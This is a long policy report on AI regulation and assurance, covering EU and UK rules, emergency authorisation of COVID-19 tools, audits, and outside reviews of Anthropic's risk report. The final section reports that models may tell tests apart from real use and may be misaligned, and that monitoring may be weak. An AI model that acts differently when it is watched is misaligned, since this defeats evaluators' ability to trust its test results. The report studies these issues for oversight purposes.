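| Scores individuals' loan applications | Shows which business function depends on the software | Makes the system high-risk |
| Software vendor, model developer and cloud company | Feeds the register of contracts and reveals shared suppliers | Identifies the provider that owes the bank documentation |
| Date of first sale and of each design change | Helps to investigate incidents | Helps decide whether the grace period still applies |
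| Manual scoring, last rehearsed in March | Shows that the service can continue | Supports the claim that staff can overrule the system |
| Groups of applicants it might treat unfairly | Little use | Needed for an assessment of effects on fundamental rights |

Most of the facts are useful under both laws, but the entries don't match one to one, because DORA's register is organised by contract and the AI Act by a system's intended purpose. If the bank also used the same model to draft letters, it might have one contract and two AI systems, only one of them high-risk. The AI Act doesn't require a general inventory, though a bank would struggle to find its high-risk systems without one. The date of first sale became this important only with the Omnibus, so a bank that had recorded only the minimum would now have to ask its vendor for it.

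### Compliance or resilience?

Evidence tailored to today's rule may show only that a firm complies with that rule. The Colorado company could have had perfect impact assessments that lost much of their legal value in a day. Its staff would also have had less time to rehearse a switch to manual work because they were preparing the assessments. Similarly, the Dutch bank could have a complete AI Act file but no working fallback.

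Only part of the evidence a company collects to comply with a rule depends on that rule. The legislature's decisions don't change what a system does, who supplies it, how often it is wrong or whether staff can replace it. An assessment of who might be harmed could still help the company defend itself against a discrimination claim. Labels such as "high-risk" depend on the rule, so a firm that recorded only the labels would have to start again.

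An assessor could use a drill to test how well a company is prepared for a change in the law. The assessor gives the company an invented but plausible rule, such as a duty to explain every automated refusal of credit, and times how long staff take to list the affected systems and produce evidence for each. A company that finishes in two days is better prepared than one that needs four months. The drill wouldn't show that the company's customers are any safer. That would still require tests of the system and its fallback.

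### Comparing regimes over time

Lending is a good area in which to compare detailed and general rules. Banks in the UK and the EU make similar lending decisions, and both already follow general operational-resilience rules. From December 2027, EU banks will also have to meet the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems. Researchers could send banks in both places the same test applications every year until 2030, then measure how many they wrongly refused, how long they took to correct those refusals and how much they spent on compliance. If EU banks improved more than UK banks after 2027, the detailed duties would have added something to the general rules. The comparison might understate the effect, because UK banks with customers in the EU may have to follow the Act too.

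The grace period allows a second comparison, between tools first sold just before the deadline and those first sold just after it. Providers may rush weaker tools to market to avoid the duties, so researchers would also need to test each tool's quality at launch.

Judging which rules survive political change requires a longer record. Researchers could list every AI protection each jurisdiction has adopted since 2024 and note each year whether it is in force, postponed, narrowed or repealed. So far, general duties look more durable than AI-specific rules, since the UK's have stayed in force while Colorado repealed its Act and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. But the UK duties are older and cover only finance, and companies have less reason to lobby against a rule that doesn't mention their product. The record should therefore also include each time an authority used a rule to make a firm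 change an AI system.

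## Emergency deployment: how much checking can be skipped?

Most laws that require checks on AI also let officials set some of them aside in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, for example, doctors faced shortages of beds and equipment and had no proven way to tell which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate. A tool that warned them a day earlier could have saved lives, and each week spent testing it would have meant more deaths. Safety reports usually leave out people who die waiting for a tool, so a regulator that counts only the harm done by products in use will tend to be too slow.

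Untested tools can also cause deaths. A faulty model may lead staff to send home a patient who needs care, and it can repeat the mistake in every hospital that installs it, when staff are too busy to question its output. It may also displace a simpler method that worked. Developers usually have the least data during an emergency, so a tool built in a hurry is less likely to be sound than one built in ordinary times.

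Whether to skip testing depends on how likely the tool is to work and how much harm it would do if it didn't. Suppose an emergency will last 100 days and proper testing takes 20. A sound tool saves ten lives a day, an unsound one causes ten deaths a day, and testing reliably tells them apart. If p is the chance that the tool is sound, using it at once saves 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) lives on average, and testing it first saves 800p. Skipping the test is better only if p is above 83%. If an unsound tool causes only one death a day, skipping is better whenever p is above 33%. Supporters of speed therefore need evidence that most emergency tools work, or that bad ones do little damage.

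### The COVID-19 prediction models

Researchers developed hundreds of prediction tools during the covid-19 pandemic. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed published models, from simple scoring rules to deep learning, that predicted who had the disease or how ill they would become. They kept updating the review until 2022. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66 models. They rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

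The last update covered research up to February 2021. It examined 606 prognostic models or tests of such models, and rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Of the 381 newly developed models, seven were at low risk. A model at high risk of bias will probably perform worse than its developers reported, but it isn't necessarily harmful. Still, a doctor reading the papers in 2020 had no good way to identify the few models that would perform as reported.

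| Fault | Share of the 606 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients | 67% | The model learns accidents of one small group |
| Incomplete or unsuitable evaluation | 56% | Nobody knows, for example, whether a "20% risk" comes true 20% of the time |
| Poor handling of missing data | 48% | Patients with complete records may differ from the rest |
| No proper allowance for overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training data) | 41% | Reported accuracy is too high |
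| No validation of any kind | 16% | The only evidence is the data that built the model |

The typical model was trained on data from 414 people, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. Reported accuracy was still high. A common measure is the C index, which is 1 when a model perfectly separates patients who will deteriorate from those who won't, and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The median reported C index was 0.81 for predictions about patients already diagnosed. In the 22 tests on new patients that the reviewers trusted, the C index ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. All 22 tests came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre, so even this evidence is narrow.

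Some studies left out patients who had neither recovered nor died when data collection stopped. Suppose that of 100 patients, 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still in hospital. If five of those 50 later die, the true death rate is 15%. Leaving out those still in hospital gives 10 deaths among the other 50, or 20%, and a model trained on that data will overestimate the risk of death.

Lack of time explains only part of this. For 151 models, a quarter of the total, the reviewers rated only the statistical analysis as a problem, and better analysis of the same data would have avoided it. Developers of 79% of the new models didn't publish the full formula, which made the models hard for others to check, yet about four in ten offered their model in a form ready for the clinic, such as a web calculator.

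The exceptions mostly had better data. The typical model for the general population drew on more than 1.6 million people. Four of the general-population models, known as QCovid, used British health records to predict hospital admission and death, and were among the seven at low risk of bias. They still underestimated the risk to the most vulnerable patients until their developers recalibrated them. Wynants and colleagues identified eight models worth testing further. A later review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, found only one score ready to recommend for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score.

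### What the X-ray models learned

Models that read chest scans did no better. Roberts and colleagues started with 2,212 studies in their 2021 review and kept 62 after screening for quality. None of the 62 models was of potential clinical use, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.

One fault was that researchers often took scans of people with COVID-19 and scans of people without it from different collections. Some used children's scans as the healthy comparison. Children were much less likely to have the disease, so a model could score well by learning to tell children from adults. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* lists other faults that Roberts and colleagues found, including datasets that were too small or too mixed, and insufficient validation.

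DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models like those in these studies and found that they owed most of their performance to such shortcuts. The usual remedy is to test a model on images from another hospital, which often exposes the problem. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites work by Pedrosa and colleagues in which models did well on data from their own collection and much worse on data from others. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that the same shortcut can exist in both places. If the second hospital also X-rays its sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises beds will pass there too. An assessor therefore has to check what the model is responding to as well as how often it is right.

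### An emergency authorisation

Most of these models never reached a regulator. One AI tool that did was COViage, made by the Californian company Dascena. The US FDA (2020), which regulates medical devices, authorised it for emergency use on 24 September 2020. The software used a patient's age, sex and five vital signs from the hospital's records to predict whether the patient was at high risk of two complications, dangerously unstable blood pressure and breathing failure that requires a ventilator. It did this once per hospital stay, and doctors couldn't make it recalculate when the patient's condition changed.

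The law set three conditions. The disease had to be serious or life-threatening. It had to be reasonable to believe that the tool "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweighed its risks, and there had to be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Normal approval requires evidence that a device is safe and effective, so the emergency route lowers the standard of proof and shortens the procedure.

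The evidence for COViage came from past records at three hospitals that had not supplied the training data, a better test than most published models had. The FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* gives the results as percentages without patient numbers, but the margins of error are enough to estimate how many patients there were.

| | Unstable blood pressure | Breathing failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested (inferred) | 165 | 186 |
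| Patients who had the complication (inferred) | 24 | 25 |
| Of those, labelled high risk | 17 (71%) | 18 (72%) |
| False alarms | 66 | 79 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 20.5% | 18.6% |

For blood pressure, the tool labelled 83 of 165 patients as high risk, including 17 of the 24 who became unstable (71%). Picking 83 patients at random would have found about 12. The five extra patients are a real gain if extra attention helps them, but the margin of error on the 71% runs from 53% to 89%. The published summary also doesn't compare the tool with the simple warning scores that nurses calculate from similar measurements. In the British test of 22 models, one such score, NEWS2, was among the two best at predicting deterioration. NEWS2 isn't an FDA-approved device, so it may not have counted legally as an alternative to the tool, though it could have been one in practice.

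The FDA waived its quality-system rules for manufacturing but kept other controls. Dascena had to report harmful events, get permission for changes, and tell customers that the FDA hadn't approved the product. Its advertising could not suggest that the tool was safe or effective. Hospitals had to train staff, who were not allowed to base decisions on the tool alone. None of the letter's 16 conditions required Dascena to measure the tool's accuracy again. A US government agency funded further evaluation in 2021, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA and Dascena partner to adapt software for predicting COVID-19 severity* (2021).

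The authorisation also had no fixed end date. It lasts until the government ends the emergency declaration behind it or the FDA revokes it, which the agency may do when the original criteria no longer hold (Federal Register, 2026). The wider public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the declaration for medical devices stayed in force. The FDA's *Remote or Wearable Patient Monitoring Devices EUAs* (2026) announces that this declaration will end on 26 December 2026. An authorisation issued in September 2020 could therefore last more than six years if nobody revoked it. The three hospitals' records from spring 2020 didn't include the variants, vaccines and treatments that arrived in that time.

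A larger share of a screening device's alarms are false where infection is rarer, even if its accuracy stays the same. In 2021, the FDA issued its first emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 screening device based on machine learning, an armband made by Tiger Tech that looked for signs of infection in the blood flow of people without symptoms. The FDA reported that in a hospital study of 467 people, 69 of them infected, the armband flagged 98.6% of the infected and cleared 94.5% of the rest, so about three in four of its alarms were right. At a school where 1% of people are infected, the same accuracy would make only about 15% of alarms right. The FDA allowed the armband only as an addition to temperature checks and barred its use for diagnosis, which limited the harm from false alarms.

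### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is also an emergency service, but the AI introduced there was supported by far better evidence. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released an experimental cyclone model that generates 50 possible scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead. The company had tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024 in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, following the methods of the US National Hurricane Center. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 km closer to the actual position than those of the leading European ensemble, which calculates the weather from physics.

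The Center has scored forecasts in much the same way for decades. It measures the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, and it compares models only on the same storms at the same times so that none benefits from easier cases. Each five-day forecast can be checked five days later. Developers can therefore test a model privately on old storms and find its failures before any forecaster relies on it, and a new model can run beside the others for a whole season.

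During the 2025 season, forecasters saw the new model's output alongside that of the physics-based models. In late October, as Hurricane Melissa strengthened in the Caribbean, about 40 of its 50 scenarios had the storm reaching Category 5, the highest category. The forecaster on duty predicted very rapid strengthening but only to Category 4, citing uncertainty about the storm's path. Melissa did reach Category 5 and struck Jamaica on 28 October. The forecaster's caution proved unnecessary this time, but the public received a forecast that a person had weighed against other evidence.

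In November 2025, Ars Technica reported preliminary figures for the Atlantic hurricane season. Five days ahead, Google's model had an average position error of 165 nautical miles (about 305 km), compared with 360 (about 670 km) for the main American physics-based model. The season had only 13 named storms, so a single unusual one can change the average a lot. The figures also don't measure evacuation, and a more accurate forecast saves lives only if the warning reaches people who have somewhere to go.

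The hurricane model had advantages that the pandemic models lacked. Developers could train it on decades of past storms, whereas in March 2020 data on COVID-19 went back only a few months. Forecasters also kept the older models running as a fallback. But some of the difference was institutional. Hospitals could have agreed on a common test set and a common score before the pandemic, then compared hundreds of similar models on the same patients. Wynants and colleagues found very few independent studies that did this.

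### The school in Minab

War leaves the least time for checking. In the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children.

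US officials quoted in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic has since been in court with the Pentagon over limits on such uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

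By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so it is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any of the information, or who saw the warnings. The explanations could also all be partly true. If a database still listed the building under an earlier use, software could have processed the entry without error and still recommended the school as a target, and a test of the software would have found nothing wrong.

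The pace is better documented than the cause. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But if a proper check of one target took an hour, the day's list would need 1,000 hours, or more than 80 people on 12-hour shifts. Knowing that a human made the final decision is of little use without knowing how many people were making those decisions and whether they could see how old the intelligence was.

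*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) makes a similar point about the drone swarms that emergency services may soon use. People have meaningful control only if they can understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. Without clearly assigned roles, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. The report calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. It reviews other people's arguments and tests no system, but its warning fits a case in which the software company, the model developer and the officials have each said responsibility lay elsewhere or claimed not to know.

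### What the law lets officials skip

The EU's AI Act normally requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk system. Article 46 lets authorities postpone it, in these steps:

1. Someone makes a justified request to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products. The reason must be exceptional and concern public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.
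2. The authority checks whether the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It may authorise the system only if it concludes that it does.
3. The authorisation covers that country, for a limited period, while the provider completes the normal assessment without undue delay.
4. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none objects within 15 days, the authorisation stands. If one does, the Commission consults those involved and decides, and the authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.
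5. Police and civil protection bodies may start first in urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to life, if they request authorisation during or straight after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

So the article waives the procedure but keeps the requirements, which makes it stricter than it first looks. It is unclear how an authority could reach the conclusion in the second step within days when the assessment that would normally support it has been postponed. For most high-risk uses the provider carries out that assessment itself, so postponing it may also save little time. Discarding results can't undo an arrest or an evacuation that relied on them. Authorities will have little reason to use the article before the delayed high-risk duties start in December 2027. Medical devices follow the exemptions in their own legislation instead.

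Separate rules let US federal agencies waive checks on the AI they use themselves. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum requiring minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices in writing for a particular system, on the ground that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

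| | US emergency authorisation for devices | Article 46 of the AI Act | US federal waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, for someone else's product | A national authority, for someone else's product | The agency that wants to use the system |
| What it relaxes | The standard of proof and some manufacturing rules | The timing of the assessment | Any of the minimum practices |
| When it ends | With the emergency declaration, or on revocation | After a limited period | No fixed date |

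Of the three routes, the federal waiver has the weakest separation between the person who wants the tool and the person who excuses it from checks, but it leaves a written reason that an auditor can examine later. None of the three covers Maven, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, the memorandum excludes national security systems, and the FDA regulates medical products. The military has its own rules, but outsiders can't easily check how it applied them.

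### Ethics with urgency

In 2020, early in the pandemic, Tzachor and colleagues proposed a principle for emergency deployment called "ethics with urgency". Kraft and Usbeck (2022) summarise its three parts in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*. Developers should consider ethical risks and wider effects throughout the design and validate that the system is robust, and independent oversight and transparency should earn the public's trust.

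This principle makes more sense as advice to prepare before an emergency. A minister may find it unhelpful once an outbreak is under way, because there is no time to do everything it asks for. A hospital network can't negotiate in a week who may share data, which patients make up the test set and who will act as independent reviewer, but it can agree on these things in a quiet year.

Kraft and Usbeck also warn of a danger that an average accuracy score would hide. Some systems detect disasters from sudden bursts of social media posts. People in wealthier areas post more, so such a system may notice a flood there sooner than in a poor district where people need more help. They want developers to report results separately for different groups and to be willing to abandon an idea. They draw these risks from earlier research and don't measure how often such problems occur.

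People can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that plans for it did not account for how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They recommend preparing abilities that would be useful in many scenarios. A network for testing models on shared patient records would qualify because, unlike a finished influenza model, it would work for a new disease.

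### A staged scheme

The evidence suggests postponing some checks and limiting what can go wrong until they are done. The table sets out such a scheme for a tool like COViage, with illustrative limits.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in advance | Hospitals agree on a test set, an existing score to beat, and the result that would stop the tool | The tool beats the existing score on patients from hospitals that didn't train it, and for each main group of patients |
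| Limited use | A few hospitals run the tool; staff keep the old score and may overrule the tool | No serious harm, and staff can explain when they overrule it |
| Live monitoring | An independent team compares predictions with outcomes every week | The tool stays above the agreed level |
| Expiry | Permission lapses after 90 days | New evidence justifies a renewal |
| Later audit | Outside auditors examine the results and the decision to skip checks, and publish a report | |

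Monitoring has the largest effect on the original dilemma. In the example with a 100-day emergency, skipping the test was worthwhile only if the tool was at least 83% likely to be sound. If monitoring exposed an unsound tool within five days, the loss would be 50 lives instead of 1,000, and using the tool at once would be better whenever it was more than 20% likely to be sound.

However, an assessor would need about 320 unstable patients, not 24, to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share that COViage caught. At the rate of instability seen in the three hospitals, that means roughly 2,200 admissions, which a network admitting 100 COVID-19 patients a day would reach in about three weeks. A single hospital might never reach that number before the wave passed, so the hospitals have to pool their results. Monitoring could still catch a gross failure much sooner.

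A successful warning can also be recorded as a false alarm, because a nurse who sees it may treat the patient early and prevent the predicted harm. One solution is to run the tool silently at some sites, hiding its predictions from staff and comparing them with what happens. Patients at those sites get no benefit from the tool in the meantime, which is easier to defend while nobody knows whether it works. The monitors should end the silent run once they know.

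An expiry date forces someone to review the tool. The FDA could revoke COViage's authorisation at any time, but an official would have to start the process, whereas an authorisation with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. A good tool could therefore become unavailable in the middle of a second wave because the paperwork is late. A short automatic extension for tools that are meeting their agreed level would reduce that risk.

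Audits after an emergency deployment should assess the decision to skip checks as well as the tool. An official who had good evidence for skipping a test may have been right to do so even if the tool later failed, while a tool that worked may only mean that an official without such evidence was lucky. Auditors can distinguish these cases only if someone recorded the reasons at the time. Longo worries that exceptional measures become normal, and a published audit is one of the few occasions when an organisation has to justify keeping them.

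The scheme depends on being able to stop and correct course. Doctors can re-examine a patient whom a tool has misjudged, and forecasters issue a new forecast every few hours. A missile strike can't be undone, and finding an error five days later doesn't help the people it killed. In targeting, the threshold therefore stays close to what it would be without monitoring, and is higher where children may be inside the building. The most important checks in targeting, such as confirming a building's current use, have to come before each strike, and if there are too few people to make them, the number of strikes has to fall.

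## Whether audits and evidence show resilience

An audit after an emergency examines decisions officials have already made, but most people who pay for audits want to know about the future. A hospital that uses AI triage software, which ranks patients by urgency, may want to know whether its staff could cope if the software failed next winter, but an auditor reviewing an emergency from last spring can report only what happened then.

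Supporters of audits argue that they create accountability, because somebody has to make a claim, show evidence for it and answer for it if it turns out to be false. Buyers and regulators can also compare organisations that are audited against the same criteria. Sceptics think that many audits reassure people without informing them. Managers who receive a clean report may stop preparing for failures that the auditor never examined, and may cut the spare staff who would have dealt with them, which could leave the organisation less resilient than if nobody had audited it.

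The two sides disagree mainly about what audits are like in practice and what readers take from them. The most direct test would compare audited and unaudited organisations during an outage like the one in September 2026. The evidence so far instead concerns whether organisations carry out audits, how well auditors do them and how much they get to see.

### What a finding supports

An auditor might report that on 12 March a hospital's emergency department worked for four hours without its triage software, and that every urgent patient saw a doctor within 15 minutes. This is useful evidence, but the conclusions it supports about next winter depend on the audit's scope, date and criterion, and on the auditor's access and independence.

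The scope was one department. If the hospital's laboratory uses software from the same supplier, a real outage would also delay blood tests, and the emergency staff have not practised working without them.

The date matters because hospitals change. If there is a 10% chance each month of a change that makes the finding false, such as the loss of several experienced nurses, the chance that the finding still holds after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

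An auditor's access affects how well they can interpret a success. An auditor who only watched the drill wouldn't know that the hospital had put four extra nurses on duty that morning, but one who could also read the staff rota would.

The criterion covered urgent patients for four hours. Amazon's outage of October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours. Good performance over the first four hours is weak evidence of good performance in the fourteenth, when staff are tired and many less urgent patients are still waiting.

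An auditor's independence affects whether the public would have seen a bad result. Suppose a badly prepared hospital would pass such a drill 30% of the time. If it can hire three auditors in turn and publish only the best report, it has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a pass to publish.

The auditor can make the drill more useful by stating the conditions under which the finding should hold, such as at least eight nurses on duty and a working laboratory. The hospital then knows when to repeat the drill.

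### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year for software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

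The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Because every auditor makes the same calculation, readers can compare employers, as supporters of audits hope. The ratio can reveal bias, but it doesn't measure whether the software picks good candidates. If a faulty update made it choose people at random, the ratios would move towards 1 and the audit results would improve, even though the software had become worse at choosing candidates.

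The law also leaves a lot to the people it regulates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to act on a disparity. Employers published only 19 audits in the first six months.

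*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, found that few of the 391 employers it examined had posted an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department responsible had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The figure counts potential violations, not companies, so it doesn't show that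 half the audits were bad. But the two totals were very different, so a common formula was not enough to make the evidence comparable. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies were also the easier cases, because they came from lists of employers that had posted audits. To find the others, the department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because such evidence had little chance of reaching it.

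The Comptroller's review was also an audit, and a more successful one. The reviewers were independent of the department and tested its hotline instead of relying on the department's description. The department agreed to adopt 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings broadly matches DLA Piper's.

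The Comptroller's office also reviewed the city's own use of AI in 2026. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. An agency that overlooks a tool, or decides it doesn't count, leaves a gap much like the one in the hiring law.

### What companies write in annual reports

UK companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and auditors must confirm that the description is consistent with the accounts. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, asked whether these descriptions could show how prepared companies are for AI. They collected 9,821 reports published by 1,362 listed companies between 2020 and early 2026. Software picked out passages containing AI terms, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each one and rated how specific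 it was.

A passage counted as substantive if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that AI "may impact our business" didn't qualify, but one saying that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date would have.

| Year | Reports that named AI as a risk | Reports that did so with substance |
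|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

In 2025, 643 of 1,561 reports named AI as a risk, but only 67 did so with substance. This supports the sceptics' worry that a document can satisfy a duty without telling readers much. Most of the other 576 did identify a particular area of risk, but didn't explain how it could cause harm or what the company was doing about it.

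The 4.3% figure partly depends on how Jaworski and Sutton scored whole reports. They gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and several vaguer ones wasn't rated substantive. They also treat the ratings as approximate, because the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

The model's labels were compared with a person's on 474 passages from 30 reports. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages that described an AI risk and wrongly flagged about 21 others, which is accurate enough to support the rising trend. It was much worse at sorting risks into ten categories, where its agreement with the person was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person labelled the passages, and all the reports came from large companies and were published in 2023 or 2024. Someone then reviewed each disagreement after seeing the model's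 answer, which may have raised the measured agreement.

Subject to that caution, the categories show which disruptions companies think about. Cybersecurity risks from AI appeared in 25.7% of the 2025 reports and regulatory risks in 20.5%. Reliance on suppliers appeared in only 12.2%, effects on the workforce in 8.5% and environmental effects in 2.9%.

Companies most often named Microsoft as an AI vendor (98 reports in 2025), followed by Google (47), Amazon (42) and OpenAI (38). In another 65 reports, the company indicated that it relied on an outside provider but didn't name it. Only 19.2% of all reports mentioned a vendor, and a mention doesn't show whether the company uses the vendor's model to draft emails or to run a critical service. A supervisor measuring concentration risk would still need the registers that firms keep.

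Only seven of the 9,821 company reports contained a passage that the model labelled as describing harm from AI. Jaworski and Sutton read these passages and judged that four of the seven reports described real incidents. They think the low number reflects where companies report incidents more than how often incidents happen.

Companies in sectors that others depend on were among the least likely to report AI as a risk. In 2025, 80% of reports from energy companies and 18 of 20 from data infrastructure companies didn't mention this risk. Energy companies may use less AI, since only 21% of their reports described using it, but 55% of the data infrastructure reports did.

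Jaworski and Sutton stress that disclosure is not a measure of exposure. A company with a vague report may have excellent plans that its lawyers would rather not publish, because specific statements can create liability. A detailed report may also have nothing to do with resilience. The £5 million example would count as substantive even if the company had no fallback for any of the three systems.

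### A review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to let outsiders see more than they publish. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Much like an assurance case, it argues through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

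In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

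Their reason affects how long the finding holds. If safeguards kept the risk low, it might stay low as models improved. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, the finding might not hold for the next model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

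Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without running their own tests or examining the company's records, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

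More access can't solve every problem, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic admitted its models may do this more often than its researchers can detect.

METR had much deeper access for a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

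The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement and its descriptions of what Anthropic removed.

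METR's reviews provide some evidence that outside scrutiny creates accountability. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A company can more easily ignore a critic who has seen only the material it chose to publish.

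### Levels of assurance

Two reviews can both be called an "independent assessment" even if one is much deeper than the other. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers can tell such reviews apart.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can detect or rule out | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
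|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model, through the interface that customers use, and some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already possible |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, samples of training logs, and staff | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | All models, processes and decisions | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
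| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Significant deception by the company | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want findings to include their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. The hospital's finding, for example, should lapse when the hospital has too few nurses. METR's October review would fall short of the first level, because the reviewers relied on a document instead of testing the models. Deeper access can strengthen a conclusion. METR (2026) reports that access to several companies' information let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

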